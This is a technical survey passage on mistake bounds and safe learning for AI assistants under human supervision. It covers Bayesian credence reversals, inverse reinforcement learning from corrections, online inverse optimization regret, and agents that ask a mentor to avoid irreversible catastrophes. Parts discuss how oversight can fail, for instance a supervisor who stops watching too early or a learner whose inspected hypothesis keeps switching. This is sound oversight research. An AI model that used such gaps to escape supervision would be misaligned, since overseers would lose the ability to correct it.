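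The halving algorithm's limit of ten mistakes is a special case. If each hypothesis is a fixed rule, the true rule gives probability 1 to everything the user does, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence never drops below 1/1,024. Each time the weighted majority is wrong, the mixture had given the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the sequence's probability at least halves, which can happen at most ten times.

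Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, for example that the user approves 70% of purchases. For yes-or-no observations, the error in each round is the difference between the mixture's probability of "yes" and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight, because the mixture's expected extra loss in a round, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared error. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, this limit is about 3.47, so the assistant's forecast is off by 0.1 or more in at most about 347 rounds on average.

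Solomonoff's mixture includes every process that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Almost any truth therefore has some weight, but no computer can calculate the mixture exactly.

### When the prior is wrong

The limits on reversals and movement use the system's own prior, so a poor prior weakens them. The prior probability of any event is at least the weight w times its true probability, so an event with prior probability ε can have a true probability as high as ε/w.

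For the assistant with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, w is 1/1,024. Four crossings of the band from 0.25 to 0.75 have a prior probability of at most 1/81. Dividing by w gives a bound of more than 12 on their true probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Ten crossings have a prior probability of at most 1/59,049, so their true probability is at most about 1.7%. Each time w is halved, the supervisor has to allow for only about a third of a round trip more. Bounds on the risk of a Bayesian system's actions depend on the weight of the truth in a similar way.

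If the prior gives the truth no weight, nothing follows. Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of user. A lenient user approves each proposal with probability 2/3, and a strict user approves each with probability 1/3, independently of her earlier answers. The assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Every approval doubles the odds that the user is lenient, and every refusal halves them. The actual user approves two proposals and then alternates between four refusals and four approvals:

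| Proposals so far | Latest answers | Odds that she is lenient | Credence that she is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 approvals | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 4 refusals | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 approvals | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 4 refusals | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |

The credence makes a full round trip every eight proposals and never settles. Under the assistant's prior, each round trip has a probability of at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the probability of ten is less than one in a trillion, yet with this user they are certain to happen. The assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly every time, but neither of its hypotheses allows for her pattern.

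Adding the pattern to the prior would solve the problem, even with a weight of only 0.001. After twelve proposals, the assistant's credence in the pattern would be almost 0.9, and its predictions would stop swinging. As with the halving algorithm, adding many hypotheses does little harm. The difficulty is thinking of the right ones, or finding a class broad enough to contain them but small enough to compute with.

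### A best model that never stops changing

Some systems act on the single best hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. One way to choose it is the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of each hypothesis to the length of the data when encoded with its help, and selects the hypothesis with the smallest total. The more probable a hypothesis makes the data, the shorter the encoding. Leike and Hutter show that this choice may never settle, even if there are only two hypotheses and one of them is true.

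Let P be the true process and Q a rival with an equally long description. The system then picks whichever has given the data so far a higher probability, which is Q when the ratio of Q's probability to P's is above 1 and P when it is below 1. Because the data come from P, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. It is never negative, but it has no upper bound.

Leike and Hutter construct Q so that the ratio keeps crossing 1 in ever smaller swings. For example, it could rise from 0.975 to 1.025, fall to 0.9875, then rise to 1.0125, with the distance from 1 halving at each fall. Each fall is certain to happen eventually, because while the ratio is above 1, every informative observation makes it either drop below 1 or climb further, and the chance that it always climbs is zero. A rise can fail, in which case the ratio sinks towards zero and the system stays with P. The first rise fails with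 a probability of at most 5%, the second at most 2.5%, and so on. These bounds add up to 10%, so the system switches between P and Q forever with a probability of at least 90%.

With smaller swings, the probability can be as close to 100% as one likes. The construction works for any true process in which, at every point, some later observation is still uncertain by at least a fixed amount.

This is consistent with the bounds on credences. If a Bayesian began with equal credences in P and Q, their credence in Q would go from about 0.494 to 0.506 during the first rise. Later swings would be smaller, and soon too small to cross any fixed band. Leike and Hutter also prove that the swings have to shrink quickly. If their sizes sum to infinity, the probability that they continue forever is zero.

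A system that chooses the best hypothesis changes its view completely with each of these tiny movements. Similarly, an assistant that asks for confirmation whenever its credence is above 0.5 could start and stop asking any number of times while its credence hardly moved. If it changed its behaviour only when the ratio had crossed a band of fixed width, Doob's inequality would limit the expected number of changes.

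The harm from endless switching depends on what the system uses the hypothesis for. Leike and Hutter cite proofs that the predictions of the chosen hypothesis still converge to those of the true one, so a user who sees only the predictions may not notice the switching. But the system has to keep replacing the hypothesis it computes with, which takes processing time. And a supervisor who inspects the chosen hypothesis to find out what the assistant has inferred about the user's wishes could get a different answer each time.

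## Learning a person's preferences from corrections

The limits on credence reversals hold only relative to the system's own prior. For repeated inverse reinforcement learning, Amin and colleagues prove a worst-case mistake bound that uses no probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function, which scores outcomes, from the person's behavior. In the repeated version, which includes the parking example, tasks may come in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. The person's hidden reward function never changes, so the bound doesn't cover drifting preferences. A mistake, or surprise, is still a shortfall of more than the tolerance ε, and the person gives a demonstration only after a surprise.

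### Why one task is not enough

Each task has a stated reward R, which the agent knows. The person judges plans by R plus her hidden reward θ. A list of numbers x describes what a plan leads to, and the plan's value to her is (θ + R)·x, the sum of each number times its weight in θ + R. In the basic version, x gives the share of time the plan spends in each possible state of the world, and θ has a weight between −1 and 1 for each state.

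Suppose the assistant has to share a document by a public link or a password-protected one. The stated reward is 0.2 higher for the public link because it is easier to open, but the user chooses the password. The assistant learns only that privacy is worth more than 0.2 to her. It could be worth 0.3 or 0.9, and these values lead to different choices if the public link's stated reward is 0.5 higher in the next task. Any single task leaves infinitely many rewards possible.

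Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes the value of all plans equally, so the best plan stays the same. Amin and colleagues prove that any other difference between two reward functions changes which plan is best in some task. They remove the harmless ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference state to zero, which leaves d weights to learn, one fewer than the number of states.

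### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball, that always contains the true weights:

1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains all possible weights.
2. In each task, choose the plan that would be best if the ellipsoid's centre were the true weights.
3. If the person stays silent, change nothing.
4. If she demonstrates a better plan, cut the ellipsoid through its centre. Keep the half whose weights favour her plan over the agent's at least as much as the centre does.
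5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around that half and use its centre from then on.

For example, suppose the user has a hidden weight of −0.8 for early flights and −0.2 for stopovers, and ε is 0.1. The assistant chooses between an early direct flight, with a stated reward of 0.3, and a later flight with a stopover, with a stated reward of 0.1. The first centre is (0, 0), so the assistant picks the early flight. To the user, the early flight is worth −0.5 and the later one −0.1. The shortfall of 0.4 is more than ε, so she demonstrates the later flight. The assistant keeps the half in which the weight for stopovers is at least as high as the weight for early flights. The new ellipse has 23% less area, and its centre is at about (−0.33, 0.33). If the same choice comes up again, the assistant will pick the later flight, even though it now acts as if the user liked stopovers.

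### Proof of the bound

Let c be the centre at the time of a surprise, and let δ be the description of the person's plan minus that of the agent's plan. The shortfall was more than ε, so (θ + R)·δ > ε. The agent's plan was the best one according to the centre, so (c + R)·δ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

(θ − c)·δ > ε

The stated reward has dropped out, and the true weights are in the half that the agent keeps.

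The cuts also keep weights close to the true ones. If a cut removes weights θ′, then (θ′ − c)·δ < 0, so (θ − θ′)·δ > ε. The absolute values of the numbers that describe a plan add up to at most 1, so those for δ add up to at most 2. At least one weight in θ′ must therefore differ from the true one by more than ε/2. The ellipsoid thus always contains every possible set of weights in which each weight is less than ε/2 from the true one. Together, these sets contain a ball of radius ε/4, even if the true weights are at a corner of the starting cube.

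The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, which just encloses the cube. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. A standard result says that every cut, followed by a new enclosing ellipsoid, multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). After M surprises, M/(2(d + 1)) is therefore at most d ln(4√d/ε), which gives

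M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 220 × 4.84, or about 1,065. The number is large because each surprise is guaranteed to remove only 4.4% of the volume, and the volume may have to shrink by a factor of about 10^21.

If there were one surprise a day, a supervisor could be giving demonstrations for almost three years, and would also have to judge every plan in between. The agent changes its mind only after a mistake, so the same limit applies to its mind changes.

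Lowering the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit by only about 507 surprises. The number of weights matters much more, since 20 weights raise the limit to about 4,360, and a world with 1,001 states raises it to about 14 million. A designer can avoid such large limits by describing outcomes with a few features, such as cost and privacy, because d is then the number of features. The tolerance can't be zero, because the limit would then be infinite, as it was for a severity threshold on a continuous scale.

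### Unavoidable surprises

Amin and colleagues also prove that an opponent can force any agent, even one that randomizes, to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The opponent asks about one weight at a time by offering a choice between doing nothing and an option that involves only that weight. He sets the stated reward so that the two look equally good given what the agent knows. The agent is wrong almost half the time, and each answer only halves the range in which the weight can lie. The opponent goes through all d weights repeatedly until the ranges are about as small as ε.

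For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this argument gives a lower bound of only about five mistakes on average, far below the upper bound of 1,065.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to learn the weights to within ε, regardless of the number of states. It builds an artificial world where, from every state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state, which is worth zero. If she stays, the state's hidden weight plus its stated reward must be at least zero, and if she leaves, the sum must be at most zero. By adjusting the stated rewards, the agent can halve the range of possible values for every weight with each demonstration. Four demonstrations determine all the weights to within 0.1, and ten to within 0.001. But the person has to decide, for every state, whether she would want to stay in it forever, which may be harder than correcting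 ordinary mistakes.

### Demonstrations that show a single run

So far, a demonstration has shown how much time the best plan spends in each state. A real person would more likely show a single run, which depends partly on luck. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person watch the agent act and object when an action is worse than the best available one by more than ε. She then takes over from that state for a limited number of steps, because if she started from the beginning, she might never reach the state where the agent went wrong.

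The agent averages a batch of these corrections before it makes a cut, so that the cut is unlikely to remove the true weights by chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted risk of failure, the number of mistakes is at most on the order of (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)). A stricter tolerance now raises this limit sharply, and lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by more than 100.

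### Few surprises without knowing the reward

An agent can stop surprising a person long before it has learned what she wants. If every task is the same, it can copy her first demonstration every time without learning more about her reward. In the flight example, an assistant that believes the user likes stopovers may never surprise her as long as the only alternative to a stopover is an early flight, but it could choose badly the first time it compares a direct flight with a stopover at the same hour.

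Amin and colleagues prove that the agent has identified every weight to within ε if no possible task could still surprise the person. They suggest that the person can stop supervising once the agent has identified the reward. But a supervisor who stops only because there have been no surprises for a long time may stop too early, since the tasks that would reveal the agent's errors may not have come up.

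In another case, the agent can set the stated rewards but not the available plans. It can identify the weights if the plans differ enough in every respect, and its estimates are more precise when the plans differ more. For example, if all the plans involve the same amount of privacy, no choice among them can reveal how much the person values privacy.

### Adding up the shortfalls

A count of surprises leaves out every shortfall below ε. An assistant that falls short by 0.09 on each of 10,000 tasks makes no mistakes by this measure, but its shortfalls add up to 900. Later research bounds this total, which is the assistant's regret compared with the person's own choices.

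*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then observes which route the user takes, but not how much better that route was. Unlike Amin and colleagues' agent, the service observes the person's choice in every round. Other researchers call the same problem online inverse linear optimization. In the results below, the d hidden weights form a vector of length at most 1, and so do the d attributes of each option.

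As in the proof above, each of the user's choices yields a cut that separates the service's estimate from the true weights. The ellipsoid method, a classic cutting-plane algorithm, limits the number of cuts until one passes close to the true weights. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit the total shortfall, because later cuts may be far from the true weights again.

The table shows how the limit has improved since Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider studied the problem in 2017. T is the number of rounds.

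| Year | Method | Limit on total shortfall, ignoring constants | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Small steps towards the person's choices | √T | Low |
| 2021 | Centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged set of possible weights | d log T | Grows with T |
| 2021 | Centre of an ellipsoid fitted to the possible weights | exp(d log d) | Grows with T |
| 2025 | Steps that depend on what the learner already knows | d log T | Low |
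| September 2026 | The same, with rescaled updates | d | Low |
| September 2026 | Weighted comparisons at many levels of precision | √d | Possibly enormous |
| October 2026 | Steps as in 2025, with updates that can be cancelled | √d | Moderate |

The 2021 methods keep a record of every past cut, so their computing time keeps growing. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) gave a faster method in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, but its limit on the total loss still grew with log T. They also showed that no learner can guarantee a total below about √d. An opponent can give each of the d weights a size of 1/√d and a random sign, then test one weight per round by offering two opposite options. Any guess has a one-half chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess adds 2/√d to the total, so the average total over d rounds is √d.

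Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, found a fast method whose limit on total shortfall doesn't depend on T. Their learner keeps an estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. After each choice, it moves its estimate towards the weights that would explain that choice, taking longer steps in directions where it has learned less. Each shortfall brings the estimate closer to the true weights by the learner's own measure of distance, apart from some overshoot. The total overshoot has a limit that depends only on d, so the total shortfall is at most about 21d.

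*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced the limit's dependence on the number of attributes, d, to √d, the best possible order. But the proven limit is about two million times √d, which is lower than 21d only if d is more than ten billion.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the limit to less than 13√d. Cai and colleagues' learner never deletes anything from its record, so each entry has to be small. Gupta and colleagues' learner makes larger entries and cancels each one once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the learner made that entry. Without cancellation, if a person kept correcting the learner in the same direction, each step could shrink to eight-ninths of the one before, and the estimate might never reach the true weights.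 For ten attributes, the limit is about 40, compared with 208 for Cai and colleagues' learner and a minimum of about 3 for any learner.

AI systems produced the main proofs in both papers, and the researchers checked them. Gupta and colleagues also report a formal verification of their results in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

### From totals back to mistakes

A limit on the total shortfall also limits the number of large mistakes. If the total is at most 40.3, no more than 403 recommendations can fall short by 0.1 or more. This can't be compared directly with the 1,065 surprises, because Amin and colleagues allow longer weight vectors. With weights on their scale, Gupta and colleagues' method has a limit of 12.75d/ε:

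| Weights | Tolerance | Ellipsoid algorithm | Limit from total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 1,275 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 12,750 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 121,000 | 12,750 |

The newer method is therefore better when there are many weights, and the ellipsoid algorithm when the tolerance is strict.

If even the smallest shortfall counts as a mistake, a finite total shortfall doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes. For example, the infinite sequence of shortfalls 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Sakaue notes that his result doesn't guarantee finitely many suboptimal recommendations. Kitaoka has proved that guarantee for a narrower case, in which attributes are whole numbers within a fixed range, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and there is always a single best option.

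The newer guarantees also allow for more human imperfection. Cai and colleagues show that the person doesn't have to choose the best option, only one that is at least as good as the recommendation by her own standards. A user who improves a draft without perfecting it gives valid feedback, and the total then measures how far the assistant's recommendations fall short of her actual choices. False feedback has to be handled separately.

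But a learner can have a low total without knowing the weights. Gupta and colleagues' learner starts with an estimate of zero, which is at most 1 away from the true weights. Their theorem guarantees only that the estimate stays within about 1.46 of the true weights, so it could end up further away than it started. A supervisor could read the estimate at any time, but it might be a poor description of what the person wants.

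### Corrections that only give a direction

Demonstrating the best plan can be difficult, especially with a robot. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the user indicate a direction instead, such as "left" or "up". The robot has a known task and must learn a safety rule with r unknown weights. It uses model predictive control (MPC), planning a short way ahead, taking the first step and then planning again.

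The robot keeps a set of possible weights, which starts as a box, and acts on the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction, on average, points towards a plan that is better overall, counting both the task and safety, so after each correction the robot removes the weights under which that correction would make the plan worse. They also assume that users step in before the robot becomes unsafe, so it also removes the weights under which its current plan is already unsafe.

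According to their analysis, each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the box has volume V, and the weights that would satisfy the user include a ball of volume v, the robot should succeed within

K = ln(V/v) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. The designer has to estimate v, since nobody knows in advance how precise the weights must be.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with simulated corrections. A robot arm with five unknown weights needed 25 to 30 corrections, while the formula gives a limit of 69. For a pendulum with two weights, all ten runs succeeded within 17 corrections. Xie and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.28 for the pendulum, but they leave out a factor of π. With that factor included, the formula gives 16.

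The formula is also slightly too optimistic for two weights, because it relies on the assumption that every correction removes at least half the area. If the remaining set is a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave five-ninths of it.

### Testing for a wrong hypothesis class

Xie and colleagues prove that if the box contains no weights that would satisfy the user, the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of the box. After K − 1 corrections, the robot therefore checks whether its estimate is very close to the edge and, if so, reports that the box is probably wrong. In a test with the pendulum and a box that was too small, the estimate moved steadily towards the edge and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections. The check can give a false alarm if the right weights are near the edge, but it gives the designer a reason to try a larger box. Amin and colleagues,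 by contrast, assume that the starting set contains the true weights.

### What happened with real users

Fifteen participants taught robots in two simulated games and one physical task. In the games, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a narrow slot. In the physical task, they pushed a robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving.

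| Task | Trials | Successful | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone (simulated) | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Robot arm (simulated) | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water (physical) | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

The averages leave out the failures, which include every game that took more than 25 corrections and every pouring trial that took more than 15. Most failures happened because participants gave wrong corrections. If a user says "up" when the drone should go down, the robot may discard the right weights, and it has no way to restore them.

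Even the successful trials didn't always teach the robot the whole rule. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone always approached the gate while climbing, and most corrections came near the top edge. The learned boundary matched the top edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect a drone trained this way to fail if its target is below the gate.

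## Errors that cannot be undone and the use of a mentor

An assistant that deletes the only copy of a file can't start again, as a simulated drone can after hitting a gate. A mistake bound gives little protection against such errors. Suppose an assistant will make at most ten mistakes, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. The chance of making all ten without a catastrophe is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and even the first mistake could cause one. To raise that chance to 99%, the designer would have to reduce the risk per mistake to about 0.1%.

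Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works. If an untried action could be fatal, the learner needs another source of information, such as a mentor (a person or trusted system that it can ask before it acts).

### Regret as a chance of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds this risk into the learning problem. In each round, the agent sees a case and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy, and takes the action the mentor recommends. The payoff is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is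 0.04.

In practice, people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent therefore never sees its payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor.

The usual aim of online learning, that regret per round shrinks towards zero, is too weak here. Many standard methods allow total regret of √T over T rounds, which is 100 when T is 10,000. An agent that took a 1% risk of a fatal error in each of those rounds would stay within that limit but have almost no chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. A longer run can carry less total risk because the designer makes the agent more cautious from the start. They also require the number of questions to the mentor to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks in a smaller share of rounds as T increases.

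### Why occasional questions are not enough

An agent that asks only sometimes has to apply the mentor's answers to other cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works when the cases are similar, and call the assumption local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in that case. Then for some constant L and all cases x and x′,

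|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Copying the mentor's action from a nearby case therefore adds little risk. But even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T provably approaches 1. For every such agent, there is a problem in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

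In the proof, each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. An opponent divides the range into equal sections and, in each section, secretly makes one action perfectly safe. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the safe action can switch at every edge without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others.

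Suppose L is 1, the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, and the opponent uses 10,000 sections. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together these risks reduce the chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With few sections, the agent could ask about each one, and with a million, wrong actions would be so safe that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 60% chance of survival.

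### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The opponent in this proof needs mentor policies that can switch between actions any number of times. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is learnable in the ordinary sense. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the cases are "smooth", meaning the opponent can't concentrate them in a tiny region. The second condition covers thresholds on a continuous scale, which have no finite mistake bound against an unrestricted opponent.

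Their algorithm uses Hedge, a relative of weighted majority that picks a policy at random according to the policies' weights:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and give each the same weight.
2. In each round, with a fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. If this doesn't happen, pick a policy at random by weight and see which action it proposes.
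4. If the mentor took the same action in a recorded case within a set distance of this one, take that action. Otherwise, ask the mentor, follow the answer and record the case.

Hedge limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the distance check limits the risk each time it does. The number of wrong actions still grows with T, but the risk of each one falls faster than their number grows. The table shows the rates when a single number describes each case. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so only the trend is meaningful.

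| Planned rounds | Wrong actions | Added risk of each | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 32% of rounds |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% of rounds |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% of rounds |

These rates get much worse when a case has many attributes, because the agent needs more examples to have one near every new case. With n attributes, the total risk falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With ten attributes and a million rounds, the same rough calculation gives an added risk of about 50% and a question in more than 70% of rounds.

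### When similar cases need different actions

The guarantee depends heavily on local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent can't succeed in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth cases.

The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs a suitable measure of distance between cases. If an assistant judges files by their names, it may treat "report-final" and "report-final-2" as almost the same case, although only one has a backup. An accurate measure would put them far apart, so the assistant would ask its mentor. Finding such a measure can require much of the knowledge the assistant was supposed to get from its mentor.

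The mentor also has to be good. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The guarantee also does not cover a user whose limits change over time.

An alarm can also use similarity to past failures. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The system then raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close enough to a state in which the person stopped it. It sets the distance so that the alarm misses at most a chosen fraction of future failures on average. With 25 recorded failures, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in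 26, or about 4%, because a new failure has that chance of being the least similar to the others. The designer needs to record some failures first, and the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 paper compares the agent's actions with what the mentor would have done in the same situations, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the mentor would have reached better situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the agent gets a reward of 1 in every round, and the other to "Hell", where it gets 0, and it can never leave either. Without help, the agent can't know which action is which before it tries one. If it goes to Hell, all its later actions are equally good, so it makes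 no further errors when compared with a mentor in the same situation.

Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the agent start from the same state and follow separate paths. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, so an agent in Hell has a regret of T − 1 if the mentor went to Heaven. The agent can't restart, some states may be impossible to leave, and the number of states may be infinite. They reach a guarantee for this problem in three steps, which they call reductions because each turns one learning problem into an easier one.

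The first step takes a learner that receives feedback in every round and has it ask for feedback only in randomly chosen rounds. If it asks in a tenth of the rounds, it learns from about a tenth of its mistakes, so a bound of ten mistakes becomes an expected bound of 100.

The second step adds the distance check from the 2024 algorithm, but it works with any suitable learner, not only Hedge. If the agent acts only within distance ε of a relevant recorded case, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

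In the third step, which doesn't change the algorithm, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent with a low enough total risk in every catastrophe problem of this kind also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. Each wrong action slightly changes the probabilities of the states that follow. If these changes add up to at most r, the agent loses at most about r per round by being in worse states, or rT over the run. Wrong actions also reduce the reward directly, but the agent takes few of them. The loss per round therefore goes to zero if r shrinks as T grows.

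The total loss of reward and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For one attribute (n = 1) and a million rounds (T = 10^6), that is about 32,000 each, ignoring constants. With ten attributes, the same formula gives a loss per round of 1% only after 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

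Their result also requires that the class of policies include the mentor's policy, that the system fully know the current state, and that it have a perfect way to measure distances. The last requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built.

### Knowing what it knows

The agents above may act wrongly if the likely harm is small. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) allows no wrong answers. Its learner must answer correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the designer sets a maximum probability of failure. The guarantee limits how many times the learner says "I don't know", even if an opponent chooses the cases.

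With a finite list of N candidate rules, the learner can answer only when all the remaining candidates agree, so it says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. The same limit applied to the verifier that must never accept a bad step. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. The halving algorithm would make at most eight wrong predictions, but any of those mistakes might allow a fight.

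A learner that must avoid all mistakes may have to say "I don't know" far more often than an ordinary learner makes mistakes. Suppose an assistant may go ahead only if every condition on an unknown list holds, and the list is drawn from n possible conditions. An ordinary learner can say "confirm first" when unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that isn't allowed even harmless mistakes may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is about a million times, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the ordinary learner.

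When the answers are numbers, the learner can do much better. Suppose a route's cost is a weighted sum of three attributes, and the learner has seen a cost of 3 for (1, 1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). It can infer that (0, 1, 1) costs 2 by subtracting the second observation from the first, but it can't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1). With d weights and exact feedback, it outputs "I don't know" at most d times. A learner that guessed three weights of 1 would fit both observations and might keep taking a worse route forever.

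A learner needs more feedback when that feedback is random. It may need 185 answers to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, the probability that a user approves a purchase. For a weighted sum with random errors, the bound rises from d to about d³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error.

### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) shows that allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of questions. For 1,024 candidate rules, the paper's simplest method answers with the majority if fewer than 32 candidates disagree, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least 32 candidates, and a mistake leaves fewer than 32. The learner says "I don't know" at most 64 times, compared with 1,023 if it can't make any mistakes. With N candidates and k permitted mistakes, the limit is (k +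 1)·N^(1/(k+1)).

They compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with a single egg has to test the floors one by one from the bottom. With two, she can skip floors until the first egg breaks, and then test the floors she skipped.

For some kinds of rule, a fast algorithm can achieve a good balance between mistakes and questions. Suppose an assistant has to reject any invoice that has at least one warning sign, but it doesn't know which of 20 features are warning signs. It rejects an invoice with a known warning sign and pays one whose features are all known to be harmless. Otherwise, if only one feature is undecided, it asks the user whether to pay, and if two or more are undecided, it rejects the invoice. A wrong rejection shows that all the undecided features on that invoice are harmless, so each mistake settles at least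 two features and each question settles one. The assistant therefore makes at most ten mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and questions combined. It never pays an invoice it should have rejected.

### Pessimistic agents

The learners above need to know which class of rules or policies to consider. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that could in principle consider any world a computer can simulate. Starting with the most credible, the agent keeps models of the world until they account for a fraction β of its total belief. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score. When β is close to 1, the agent can reject a plan because of a single unlikely model.

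A mentor prevents the agent from being too cautious to achieve anything. The agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world-model. If the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. The agent also lets the mentor act whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

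Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers couldn't have described the event. For example, the event could be deleting a file that has no backup. One possible model of the world, a "twin", is identical to the real world until someone deletes such a file, after which every reward is zero forever. Before the first deletion, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the agent's credence in one relative to the other never changes. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that deletes the file then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

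The probability that the agent breaks such a precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the twin. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep this probability to 1%. The proof uses Doob's inequality to show that the true model's credence is unlikely ever to fall very far. This is the same betting argument that limits credence reversals.

The theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, but only for events that a program within a chosen computing limit can detect. It also applies to harmless events, so an assistant that has never booked a train may need the mentor to do it first. Once someone has caused an event, the theorem gives no assurance that the agent won't cause it again.

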